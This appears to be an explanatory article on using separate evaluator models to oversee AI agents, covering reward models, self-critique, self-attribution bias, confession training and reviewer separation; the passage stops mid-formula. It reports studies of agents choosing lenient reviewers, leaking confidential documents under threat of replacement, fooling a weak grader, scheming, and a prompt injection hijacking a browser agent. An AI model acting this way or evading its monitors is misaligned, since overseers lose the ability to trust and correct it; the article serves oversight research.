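# Separate evaluator models for overseeing AI agents

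## Agents, evaluators and the problem of supervision

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task by taking actions, such as editing a file, sending an email or moving money. Most current agents are large language models that can call software tools. The model reads the task and the record of what has happened so far, writes its next action, receives the result and repeats these steps until the task is finished. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from scores on its behaviour, an agent's way of choosing actions is usually called its "policy". *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) defines a policy as a mapping from the history of actions and observations to a probability for each possible next action.

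Someone or something has to check that an agent's actions are the ones the user wanted. A person can do this, the agent can review its own work, or a developer can add an evaluator, a second model that judges the agent's outputs or actions. Engineers also call this model a monitor, a reviewer or an overseer. How much protection it adds, especially when it is smaller or weaker than the agent, depends on what the two models share and how the evaluator's verdicts are used.

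### The reward model

Separate evaluators are older than agents built on language models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and game-playing systems on goals that people can easily recognise but cannot write down as a formula, such as a good backflip. Having a person score every moment of training would have been far too expensive, so they showed contractors pairs of one- or two-second clips, asked which clip was better, and trained a second neural network to predict the answers. This kind of network, trained on human judgements to score outputs, is called a reward model. The agent then learns from its scores.

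The mathematics is short. The reward model gives each clip a total score R, and the predicted chance that a person prefers clip A to clip B is

e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)).

When two options have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person will choose either one is 50%. A one-point lead raises the chance for the higher-scoring option to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the choices people made. Meanwhile, the agent practises to raise its predicted scores, and people compare some of its new behaviour. The contractors judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and about an hour of human time was enough to teach the backflip.

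Language-model developers use the same idea in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between alternative answers and fit a reward model to those preferences. Finally, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process, alongside methods that reward answers a program can verify. In Lambert's account, the reward model usually starts as a copy of the instruction-following model it will later grade, so even this classic evaluator is only partly separate.

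### Why people cannot check all the work

A reward model applies a small amount of human judgement to a large amount of behaviour. That judgement still has to be sound, and for agents it is inadequate in two ways.

The more obvious shortage is reviewers' time. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) write in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, three of the largest AI developers, report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. They quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They think the volume of work threatens to overwhelm reviewers long before AI produces anything experts can't understand. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) presents an economic model in which agents' output grows with computing power while oversight grows only as fast as people can supply it, so the share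 of work that people can verify shrinks towards zero. This result follows from the model's assumptions and nobody has measured it, but it is hard to see how human attention could grow as fast as computing power.

Spot checks are of limited use because a rare but serious failure can take thousands of checks to find. Bodkin and colleagues calculate how many randomly chosen pieces of work an auditor must examine to find at least one failure. If 5% of the work is faulty, 90 checks give a 99% chance of finding a failure. If one piece in a thousand is faulty, the same chance requires about 4,600 checks.

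*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that supervision also breaks down when the agent works outside the reviewer's expertise, and adding more reviewers of the same kind does not help. Scalable oversight, in its older sense, means methods that help a limited supervisor judge work it could not judge reliably unaided. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) defines the problem to include any weak evaluator overseeing a more capable system, whether or not the evaluator is human. The best-known proposals are recursive reward modelling, in which already trained agents help people evaluate the next one, and debate, in which two models argue opposite sides before a judge.

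In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues showed how to study the problem before any system outperforms every expert. They chose tasks on which a model already beat ordinary people but still made frequent mistakes, then let non-experts question the model by chat. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and on timed reading comprehension, people using the model scored about 10 percentage points above the model alone and up to 36 points above their own unaided scores. The experiment was small, with four people's answers counted per task. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a leading developer using such scalable oversight protocols in production.

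### Is checking easier than doing?

These methods assume, as Leike and colleagues state, that for many tasks worth automating, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. If this is true, people can train agents to do things they could not do themselves, and a weak evaluator may be able to supervise a strong agent.

Bonato (2018), a mathematician, uses sudoku to explain the gap between checking a solution and finding one. Checking a filled grid means scanning nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes for the digits 1 to 9, while completing a partly filled grid can be hard. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) attributes the difference to search, because producing a solution requires searching a vast space of possibilities, while judging one requires looking at a single candidate. It adds a qualification relevant to agents: where no exact check exists, the verdict only estimates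 quality, so choosing outputs by it raises their average quality but does not guarantee that any one output is correct.

Sudoku is a favourable example, though, because it belongs to NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. For other problems, checking is harder than producing an answer. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no procedure can decide for every possible program whether it will stop. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) gives part of the reason, which is that having more correct answers makes it easier to produce one, while the checker may have to judge borderline cases. This does not always hold, since there are infinitely many odd numbers and they are easy to recognise. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that checking also loses its advantage when the agent's whole output is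 "yes" or "no", because checking it amounts to answering the question again. Checking is then easier only if the agent must also explain its answer.

The assumption becomes doubtful when real agents write software. Suppose an agent changes 400 lines in a codebase of several million. The new code runs and passes its tests, but the way it stores data is safe only if another team's service never has two copies running at once. Every changed line looks fine by itself. A reviewer who approves the change is in effect vouching that no such conflict exists anywhere, but has no complete list of things to check, like the sudoku checker's 27 groups. The essay *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* bases its case against the optimistic view of checking on flaws like this one, which a reviewer does not know to look for.

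Finding a flaw in an agent's work may take days, but confirming it may take minutes once somebody points to it, so a weak judge could rely on a capable critic to find it. Debate is based on this hope. It requires a critic that can find the flaw and is disposed to report it. An agent that is hiding something also has an advantage over both critic and judge, because it needs only one good hiding place, while they have to check all of them.

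Direct measurements modestly support the assumption. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models checked their own step-by-step solutions to difficult mathematics problems, and human annotators supplied the right verdicts. Each model judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had solved correctly. But a checker that marked every step "correct" would score exactly the share of steps the model had solved correctly, so the result shows only that the models did better than such a checker, not that they caught most errors. Checking a step in a proof is also a much narrower task than checking the design of a large system.

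### Five arrangements

Even when checking a task is easier than doing it, it still matters who checks. The arrangements below range from no separate check to an evaluator from another company. "Weights" are the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour.

| Arrangement | Same conversation as the agent? | Same weights? | Same developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the agent's own prompt | Yes | Yes | Yes |
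| Self-critique in the same conversation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Same model in a fresh context | No | Yes | Yes |
| Different model, same developer | No | No | Yes |
| Different developer's model | No | No | No |

Rules in the prompt are the easiest safeguard to add. The developer writes "never send customer data outside the company" into the agent's instructions and relies on the agent to comply. The weakness is that the rule sits in the same stream of text as everything else the agent reads. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in that other text to redirect the agent from the user's task. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) describes a case in which text hidden in a webpage sent Comet, Perplexity's agent, to a user's banking site to extract login details.

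In self-critique, the model judges or revises its own output in a second pass, with its earlier reasoning and any injected text still in view. In fresh-context review, the same model judges the action in a new conversation that does not present it as the reviewer's own earlier turn. This can remove the influence of the earlier reasoning, but the model still has the same gaps in its knowledge. A different model has different weights, though one from the same developer may have learned from much the same data by much the same methods. Using another developer's model reduces the similarity further but does not eliminate it, since developers draw on overlapping public text.

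An evaluator's separation from the agent is distinct from its strength, but experiments can easily confound the two, because replacing an evaluator with a better model from another company changes both. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) offers limited evidence about their separate effects. On MMLU, a checker of the same size from a different model family detected errors as well as a substantially stronger one did. On open-ended trivia questions, the stronger checker did better, presumably because it knew facts that the first model lacked.

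### Three uses of a verdict

An evaluator's verdict can be used to train the agent, block an action or alert a person after the agent has acted, and the same mistake has different consequences in each case.

In training, the evaluator's verdict becomes a score, and training adjusts the agent to raise that score, as with a reward model. The evaluator's mistakes therefore affect the agent's later behavior. For example, if the evaluator overrates confident-sounding reports, the agent learns to write them.

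An evaluator that blocks actions has to judge every action it covers before the action takes effect. It must answer quickly, and a wrong refusal stops legitimate work. Blocking also uses computing power. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic's real-time classifiers, which detect policy violations in a model's outputs, at first added over 20% to the cost of running the model. Anthropic later cut this to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and the expensive analysis only on the small share that the check flags.

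An alert comes after the fact, so the evaluator has time to read a whole session, but the harm may already be done. In March 2026, an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive data for two hours before anyone caught it. People also have to review the alerts, and their time was already scarce. Srikumar and Nguyen point to cybersecurity, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many false, and routinely miss the critical ones.

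### Measuring an evaluator

Evaluators make two kinds of error. The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of bad actions that the evaluator lets through. The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of acceptable actions that it flags or blocks.

Suppose an evaluator gives each of ten actions a suspicion score from 0 to 100. The four bad actions score 90, 80, 60 and 30, and the six acceptable ones score 70, 40, 25, 20, 10 and 5. If the evaluator flags everything above 50, it misses one of the four bad actions (a miss rate of 25%) and wrongly flags one of the six acceptable ones (a false-alarm rate of about 17%). Lowering the threshold to 28 reduces the miss rate to zero but doubles the false-alarm rate to 33%. Neither rate means much without the other, because an evaluator can achieve a miss rate of zero by flagging every action.

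The AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures how well the scores separate bad cases from acceptable ones without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Four bad and six acceptable actions make 24 pairs. The bad actions with scores of 90 and 80 each rank above all six acceptable ones, the one with 60 ranks above five, and the one with 30 ranks above four. The bad action ranks higher in 21 of the 24 pairs, so the AUC is 0.875.

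An evaluator with a respectable AUC can still raise too many false alarms to be usable, because bad actions are rare in real work. Suppose 10 actions in 10,000 are bad and the evaluator keeps the error rates it had at the threshold of 50. It will catch seven or eight of the ten and raise about 1,665 false alarms. If a person has to read every flagged action, there will again be too many to review.

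Test results also depend on where the errors in the test came from. An evaluator may catch most errors that researchers planted or another model made, but do much worse on those of the agent it supervises. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* warns of such "false confidence" when an evaluator and an agent share failure modes, because their errors become correlated and work can look verified while its real quality falls.

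## The agent checking itself

When an agent reviews its own work, the same weights produce and evaluate it, so the risk of shared failure modes is as high as it can be. Developers use self-checking anyway because it costs little and the agent has already read the task material. They write rules into the agent's prompt, have it criticise and revise its drafts, or train it to report its own misbehaviour.

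### Rules in the prompt

A language model writes an action one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it, including any rules in the prompt. Because developers train models to follow instructions, a rule makes compliant actions more likely. But nothing compares the finished action with the rule, so nobody learns of a violation unless something else inspects the agent's actions.

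A developer can instruct an agent to report violations. *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested how well this works on models that are good at calling software tools, so that a missing report suggests unwillingness more than inability. The models could call an AI monitor or human monitors of differing strictness. Even when the instructions required or rewarded reporting, the models called stricter humans less often and almost never called the lead, who was the strictest. They called junior reviewers about as often as the AI monitor, and some models called them more often. An agent that can choose its own reviewer is therefore likely to choose a lenient one.

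### Critique and revision

A critique-and-revise loop produces a verdict on the model's draft, which a rule alone does not. The model writes a draft, is told to look for faults, writes a critique and then uses it to rewrite the draft. It can repeat the loop on the new draft. The wording of the instruction matters a lot. The critic prompt in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) tells the model not to assume that the answer is either correct or wrong, and to flag an error only if it can identify a specific mistake.

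The best-known use of the loop is in training. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to make an assistant less harmful without having people label harmful answers. In the paper's worked example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and a model trained only to be helpful recommends an app. The researchers then ask the model to identify anything harmful or illegal in its response. It answers that the hacking would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. When they ask for a rewrite, it advises the user against hacking. They drop the critique and use the original request and the rewritten response as a training example.

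Each critique followed a written principle that the program picked at random from a "constitution" of 16. The team ran four rounds of critique and revision on each of about 183,000 prompts. They found on inspection that the first revision almost always removed most of the harmful content. Later revisions kept raising the harmlessness scores from a reward model, while helpfulness scores fell. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and for large models, asking for a revision without a critique worked about as well. The gain in those models therefore seems to have come from the request for a less harmful version, so it is weak evidence that they could diagnose their own faults.

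In the second stage of Constitutional AI, a separate "feedback model" compares pairs of answers against the principles, so this stage, unlike the first, is not strictly self-checking. The feedback model's choices train a reward model, which in turn trains the assistant. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes both stages in Claude's training. All of this checking happens during training, and the method does not make the finished assistant review an action before taking it.

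Six months before Constitutional AI, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI had trained models to write critiques of summaries. According to OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), people who saw the critiques found 50% more flaws in model-written summaries than people who didn't. When the summaries contained a subtle, deliberately planted flaw, the critiques raised the share of people who spotted it from 27% to 45%. The full paper, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), adds that people edited only 15.3% of the model critiques they used.

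The study also compared how well a model could judge whether its own answer was flawed with how well it could write a specific criticism that a person would understand. The models were better at judging, so they detected some problems that they could not or did not describe. This gap did not appear to shrink in larger models. A self-critique that reports no errors is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, since the same model might have marked the answer as flawed if asked a yes-or-no question.

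### Why self-correction failed in reasoning

A model can usually spot harmful advice in its own output by reading it, but to find a mistake in its reasoning, it has to redo the work with the same abilities that produced the mistake.

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two other models. Each model answered a question, then reviewed its answer and answered again, for up to two rounds, without being told whether it was right. GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. Earlier studies had reported gains because they used the correct answers to stop the process whenever the model was already right. This has limited practical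 use, since a developer who already has the correct answers has little need for the model. With that help, GPT-3.5's mathematics score rose from 75.9% to 84.3%.

The arithmetic of self-correction is unforgiving for a model that is usually right. Let *a* be the share of first answers that are correct, *f* the chance that a review fixes a wrong answer and *b* the chance that it spoils a correct one. Accuracy after the review is

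a(1 − b) + (1 − a)f,

so the review helps only if f/b is greater than a/(1 − a). At GPT-4's starting accuracy of 95.5%, that ratio is about 21. If the review spoils just 5% of the correct answers, the model loses 4.8 percentage points, which is more than it could gain by fixing every wrong answer. Stopping the loop at correct answers sets *b* to zero, so accuracy cannot fall. Without that help, GPT-3.5 turned more correct mathematics answers into wrong ones than the reverse. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

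Huang and colleagues also found better uses for the same computing power. When copies of one model criticised each other's mathematics answers, they reached 83% accuracy using nine responses, while a majority vote over nine independent answers reached 88.2%. An earlier study had reported that self-correction helped on a constrained writing task. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirements into the first prompt, the model scored 81.8, and a round of self-correction lowered the score to 75.1. If a developer knows a requirement in advance, stating it at the start can work better than asking the model to check for it later.

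The models in that study are long out of date, and researchers have since trained models specifically to correct themselves. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) describes two such methods, SCoRe and S²R, which use reinforcement learning to improve a model's corrections. Without such training, models still have trouble reviewing their own work. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites work by Tsui in which 14 open models often failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected identical errors when these were presented as outside input. The average rate of this "blind spot" was 64.5%.

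Self-correction does not reliably improve with a stronger model or a longer review. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) summarises Li's finding that weaker models correct a larger share of their own errors than stronger models do, because the stronger models' remaining errors are deeper. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) found that small language models become less accurate as their self-correction gets longer.

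An agent's self-review may find many errors and still be a poor safeguard. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), one model answered questions and a reviewer could send the answers back. When the model reviewed itself, it caught more errors than any other reviewer, but it also rejected 35% of the correct answers, and accuracy did not rise significantly. It needed 6.6 rejections for each useful repair. The wrong rejections did little damage only because the model usually kept its answer. In 18 such cases, it repeated the correct answer 15 times and changed it to a wrong one three times. If it had acted on all 18 rejections, accuracy would have fallen below the level with no review. When an evaluator blocks an action, the agent cannot disregard a wrong rejection in this way.

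### Self-attribution bias

This trouble may come partly from the conversation where the review takes place and partly from the model itself. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) separated the two causes by keeping the action the same and changing only where it appeared.

Self-attribution bias is a model's tendency to rate an action as safer or more correct when the layout of the conversation implies that the model took it. In the baseline, the model judges an action in a new conversation, where the action is part of the user's message. In the "previous-turn" format, the action appears as the model's earlier message, and the user then asks for a rating. In the "same-turn" format, the model writes the action and rates it within a single response.

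The researchers tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on four coding and tool-use datasets:

- Models wrote patches for real software problems and rated their correctness from 0 to 10. The projects' own tests showed which patches worked.
- The researchers planted comments in the code that told the model to do something unsafe, such as building a database query that an attacker could exploit. They kept only the patches in which the model had obeyed, then asked for a risk rating or a decision on approval.
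- Models rated 200 computer-use scenarios that the researchers had prepared, half of them involving phishing or scam emails.
- In a simulated company, an assistant under threat of replacement could forward confidential documents to outsiders, and then rated the risk of what it had done.

On code correctness, the AUC was 0.99 in a fresh conversation, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. The chance of ranking a random faulty patch above a random working one therefore rose from about 1% in a fresh conversation to 11% in the same-turn format. Self-attribution raised the ratings of faulty patches more than those of working ones, which made the two groups harder to tell apart. A stricter threshold would therefore not fully solve the problem, as it would have if all ratings had risen equally.

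In one setting, the bias made a model five times as likely to approve a patch that had followed a prompt injection. The computer-use tests produced more extreme cases. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but at 0 when the disclosure appeared as its own action. Large swings in the other direction were five to ten times rarer.

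Telling a model who wrote a patch had little effect on its ratings. When Khullar and colleagues presented a patch in a fresh conversation and called it the model's own, called it another model's or named no author, the model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other. But all ten judges in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) scored text higher when a label called it their own than when it credited someone else. On moral questions, models in *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) committed more readily to a view when the prompt called it their own past judgement than when it credited another AI. The gap was 31 to 74 percentage points in older models and 5 to 27 in newer ones. Labels may matter more for questions of taste or morals than for code, where the model can inspect the risks directly.

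When the researchers let Claude Sonnet 4 do more hidden reasoning before rating the risk of code, the bias neither shrank nor grew steadily. The bias did not appear in every combination of model and task. The tests used short exchanges, so its size in a session with hundreds of actions is unknown.

### Why tests miss the bias, and what a fresh context fixes

Developers often test evaluators on a fixed set of labelled actions that they can reuse for each new version, and those actions usually came from other models or people. The bias is strongest when a model judges something it has just generated. On code, it often vanishes when another model wrote the patch, even if the conversation presents the patch as the rater's own. The AUC on such patches was 0.99 in both formats that attributed the patch to the rater, so a developer testing on them would see no reason to avoid those formats. Asking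 the agent a follow-up question also takes less computation than opening a new conversation, because the system can reuse its processing of the earlier text.

The mistake then leads the developer to set the approval threshold too low. Suppose faulty patches in the test collection rarely score above 5 out of 10, and the developer approves everything that scores 7 or more. If the agent rates its own faulty patches two or three points higher in real use, many of them will pass. The developer can detect this problem only by having the agent produce new actions during the test and rate them.

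The remedy in this experiment is to copy the action into a new conversation and ask the model to judge it there. The baseline score of 0.99 came from models judging their own patches, so the result does not show that the evaluator has to be a different model. The result also does not rule out a benefit from using a different model. A score of 0.99 leaves almost no room for improvement, and a second model's different knowledge would matter most on errors that the first model cannot recognise in any format. A model's preference for its own writing style can also persist in a new conversation.

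Evidence for a fresh context is less clear when the task is to find mistakes in a piece of work. *Cross-Context Review* argued for reviewing in a new session and reported an advantage on 30 pieces of work that contained 150 known errors. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reanalysed the data and found no significant difference between the fresh session, with an F1 score of 28.6%, and the original session, with 27.1%. F1 combines the share of real errors that a reviewer finds with the share of its flags that are right. A perfect score is 100%, so both sessions did poorly. The fresh reviewer also did not see the original request, and not knowing what the user wanted may have offset any benefit from the new session. A fresh-context review of an agent's action should therefore include the user's request, even though it leaves out the agent's side of the conversation.

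### What the agent may know

The argument for self-checking is that an agent may have information about its answers that the transcript leaves out. Suppose a user hints at the answer they hope for, and the assistant gives it. If the answer looks reasonable, an outside reviewer cannot tell whether the assistant would have answered differently without the hint, but the network that computed the answer may contain that information. Researchers call this advantage privileged access. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) cites earlier work by Binder and colleagues in which models predicted their own behaviour better than other models could. The OpenAI result on unstated flaws is consistent with this, since those models had more information about their answers than their critiques contained.

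Privileged access does not help with an error the agent has not recognised. In its research on covert sabotage by AI models, Anthropic draws a related distinction between models that miss a harm and models that recognise it and act anyway, and says the two need different safeguards. An honest report could expose an agent that recognises the harm, but an agent that has missed it will sincerely report that nothing is wrong.

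Even when the information is there, an ordinary follow-up question may not bring it out. Researchers have therefore tried to train the reporting itself.

### Training an agent to report

One method is self-report fine-tuning, proposed by Li et al. (2026) in *Spilling the Beans*. Chaurasia, Tan and Li describe the training data as short exchanges with two questions. The model first answers a factual question, lying in half the exchanges. The user then asks whether it lied, and the model answers truthfully. Li et al. then questioned models with hidden objectives, a much more serious matter than a false fact. The trained models revealed these objectives with an F1 score of 0.98, while the untrained baseline lied and scored 0. Chaurasia, Tan and Li note that the model also makes more factual mistakes on questions like those in its training, perhaps because half the example answers are false.

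In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI asked a model to complete a task and then write a separate report on whether it had followed its instructions. A language model acting as judge scored the report only for honesty. That score did not affect the reward for the task, so a model that earned a high reward by cheating keeps that reward if it admits to cheating. *Split Personality Training* (2026) summarises the result as a low rate of missed misbehaviour.

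It is less clear how much of this is due to the training. GPT-5-Thinking, the model they trained, already confessed well when asked, and training improved its confessions only modestly. When the researchers examined the failures, they found confusion or ambiguity but no deliberate omissions, before or after training. The improvement may therefore reflect more thorough reports as much as greater honesty. In a more telling experiment, they trained the model with a weak grader that it could fool. The model learned to fool the grader but confessed to doing so nearly every time. Joglekar and colleagues did not repeat this run without confession training, so it is unknown how much that training contributed.

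The method still depends on a second model, because a separate judge scores the confessions during training. That judge can reward only the honesty it recognises. The hope is that the agent will learn a habit of honest reporting that carries over to cases where the judge cannot tell whether a report is honest.

*Split Personality Training* separates the reporter from the agent more than confession training and self-report fine-tuning do, since those methods alter the same weights that do the task. It trains an honest persona into an adapter, a small set of added weights that is switched off while the main model works and switched on for the review. Training the persona therefore cannot change how the main model behaves.

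### Self-reports against outside monitors

Self-reports show that privileged access matters in practice only if they outperform an outside monitor of similar ability. *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* describes one such result. Lee and colleagues (2026) trained agents to call a reporting tool when the agents were scheming, or covertly working against the people they served. This reduced undetected scheming more than matched external monitors did. But the study also raises the objection that teaching a model to call a tool does not directly make it more willing to report on itself.

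*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* made a broader comparison with one model, Qwen3.6-27B. The researchers added an "observer" role, which has the assistant's weights and reads the same conversation but speaks about the assistant in the third person. They trained it to predict how the assistant would answer a prompt and to explain answers shaped by a hidden instruction, such as one to speak like a pirate. They then tested it on behaviors quite different from those in training, including changing answers to please the user, lying under pressure and cheating on coding tasks. These are the average AUCs for each method without reasoning before the verdict.

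| Method | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Observer with the assistant's weights | 0.907 |
| Assistant with the same training, asked about itself | 0.877 |
| Assistant with general honesty training | 0.864 |
| More capable outside model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Original assistant, asked a follow-up question | 0.776 |
| Two larger outside models trained on the observer's data | 0.684 and 0.647 |

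The observer beat a more capable outside monitor, and its largest gains were on answers that shifted with the user's views or the model's own values, where a single transcript shows little. This is what we would expect if the observer had privileged access. The researchers offer the comparison in the last row as their direct evidence for such access, but it is less convincing. The two models in that row had no access to the assistant's weights, but they also scored far below an outside monitor with no special training, so something other than the lack of access may have held them back.

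The observer's lead over outside monitors also depended on how the methods gave their answers. When each method could reason before stating a probability, the observer scored 0.823 and GLM-5.3, a much larger outside model, scored 0.822. The assistant's answers contained no written reasoning, so the outside monitor lacked evidence it might have in practice. The test for cheating on code had only 40 cases.

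Training the observer changed the assistant too. Asking the assistant a plain follow-up question gave an AUC of 0.776 before the training and 0.892 afterwards. The researchers could not establish why. They point out that, conversely, an assistant whose training had gone wrong might corrupt the observer that shares its weights. They also advise against using the observer's reports to train the assistant, because the assistant could learn to evade the observer.

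## What changes when the checker is separate

An evaluator can have a narrower job than the agent, read different material, or run on different weights. Changing the job and the material takes only a new conversation with new instructions, but using different weights requires a second model.

### A narrower job

Developers train agents to finish tasks, which can conflict with refusing an action that a task seems to need. Suppose the quickest way for an agent to repair a broken build uses a password it has no permission to use. If the agent also decides what counts as permission, a strict reading would rule out the quickest repair. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues argue in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (2026) that this creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as "just another obstacle to overcome". OpenAI's Auto-review therefore uses a second agent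 whose only job is to decide whether the proposed action should run. Using a separate model call for this decision also makes the approval policy easier to test and improve.

The argument is reasonable, but Trębacz and colleagues do not compare Auto-review with an agent that approves its own requests under the same policy, so the size of the benefit is unknown. New instructions also do not change the model's training. Auto-review runs on GPT-5.4 Thinking, and any habits that model acquired while learning to finish tasks may carry over to its reviews. A developer can train a model specifically to review, but the reviewer may still share weights with the model that does the work. For example, OpenAI trained its code reviewer as part of gpt-5-codex, which also writes code.

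In *You've got it*, the blogger henryaj objects that giving the evaluator a narrower job is not enough when it and the agent are both copies of Claude. An aircraft's terrain-following radar measures the ground directly and is a different kind of system from the pilot, whereas two copies of a model apply the same standards for good work. The comparison is fair when both copies also have the same information. Changing what the evaluator reads is the easiest way to make it less dependent on the agent.

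### What the evaluator reads

Suppose an agent reads a webpage with a hidden instruction to upload the user's passwords, and proposes the upload. An evaluator that receives only the user's request and the proposed action has an easier decision, because nothing in the request calls for an upload. It does not have to recognise the trick, because it never saw the text that misled the agent. Checking the action in a new conversation can also remove the self-attribution bias that Khullar and colleagues measured.

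This protection depends on what the developer passes to the evaluator. According to OpenAI's *running codex safely*, the company's coding agent sends the reviewer the planned action and "recent context", which could include the webpage. The action itself can also contain an attacker's text, for instance as a comment in a command. A separate evaluator may therefore still see some of the attacker's text, and a developer who strips out more text to prevent this may also remove information the evaluator needs.

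Farrag (2026), in *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, measured how much a reviewer loses without the conversation behind a design. The title refers to a workflow in which a person develops a design with one AI session (the elephant), then fresh sessions without that history (the goldfish) review the document. Farrag planted nine defects in each of 47 public software designs and wrote a a conversation for each in which a developer and an assistant had agreed on the details. In one conversation, the developer asks for chat commands to expire after 60 seconds, but the document says five minutes. The same Claude Opus model then reviewed each document in new sessions, three times with the conversation and three times without it.

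| Planted defect | Found with the conversation | Found without it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed decision missing from the document | 94.8% | 62.4% |
| Requirement that contradicts the agreement | 98.3% | 0.2% |
| Error visible in the document itself | 87.5% | 88.4% |

The 0.2% is low partly because Farrag discarded contradictions that a reviewer could spot from the document alone. Farrag didn't filter the missing decisions this way, so they better measure what a reviewer loses without the conversation. Repeating the review without the conversation found few of them. Of 140 omissions that a reviewer had missed in two sessions, a third session found 11, while a reviewer with the conversation found 121.

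Reading the conversation barely hurt the reviewer's performance on errors visible in the document, even though the prompt presented the conversation as the reviewer's own earlier exchange. But the reviewer had written neither the design nor the conversation, and self-attribution bias is weaker in such cases. Farrag's study also used language models to score the reviews, without an independent set of human labels.

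Farrag's results suggest that an agent's evaluator should see all of the user's messages, not just the original request, because later messages may change what was agreed. Asking the agent to summarise the agreement would save space, but a misled agent could then mislead its evaluator.

### A model's preference for its own answers

Some biases persist in a new conversation because they come from the model's weights. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) defines self-preference as a model's tendency to favour its own outputs over text from other models or people. The paper distinguishes this from self-recognition, a model's ability to tell which outputs are its own, because a model can prefer its own text without recognising it.

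Self-preference persists in recent models. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on 620 clinical questions from US physicians. Each model answered the questions, then ranked all eight answers to each one without knowing which model wrote them. The study compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it, so that a model was not counted as biased for writing good answers. All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. Showing which model wrote each answer reduced the bias slightly, so hiding names is not a remedy.

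A model's preference for its own answers can come from its mistakes as well as its style. If it wrongly identifies a treatment as the best one, it will recommend that treatment and give high rankings to answers that do the same. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with checkable answers to separate justified from harmful self-preference. Much of the self-preference in capable models was justified because their answers were better. The harmful kind persisted on questions that the judge itself answered badly, and stronger models favoured their own wrong answers more than weaker models did. Reasoning at length before the verdict reduced harmful self-preference.

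If the bias extends to related models, switching to another model from the same developer only partly fixes it. A Qwen judge may, however, prefer Qwen's answers simply because they are good. To separate bias from quality, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, compared how judges from different families rated answers from the same family. In all four families of open-weight models that they tested, answers received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from judges of their own family than from the others. Familiarity may explain much of this, as judges could predict same-family answers more easily, and accounting for that cut the estimated effect by 61%. The judges were also inconsistent. In 55% of comparisons, they picked a different winner when the order of the two answers was swapped.

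Other tests give mixed results on how common family bias is. *Play Favorites* (2025) found it in GPT and Claude judges but not in Llama or Mistral ones. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no significant effect in any of the three families whose answers it examined. In *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, leading models showed no strong tendency to pass responses from their own family. CAREBench is the closest of these to an evaluator's work because its judges decide whether a response is acceptable, not which of two is better. Developers should test for family bias in the particular pair of models they use rather than assume it exists.

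### When both models make the same mistake

An evaluator with no favouritism at all can still fail on the cases where the agent fails. Let *p* be the chance that the agent errs on a case, *q* the chance that the evaluator errs on it and *r* the correlation between their errors. The chance that both err is

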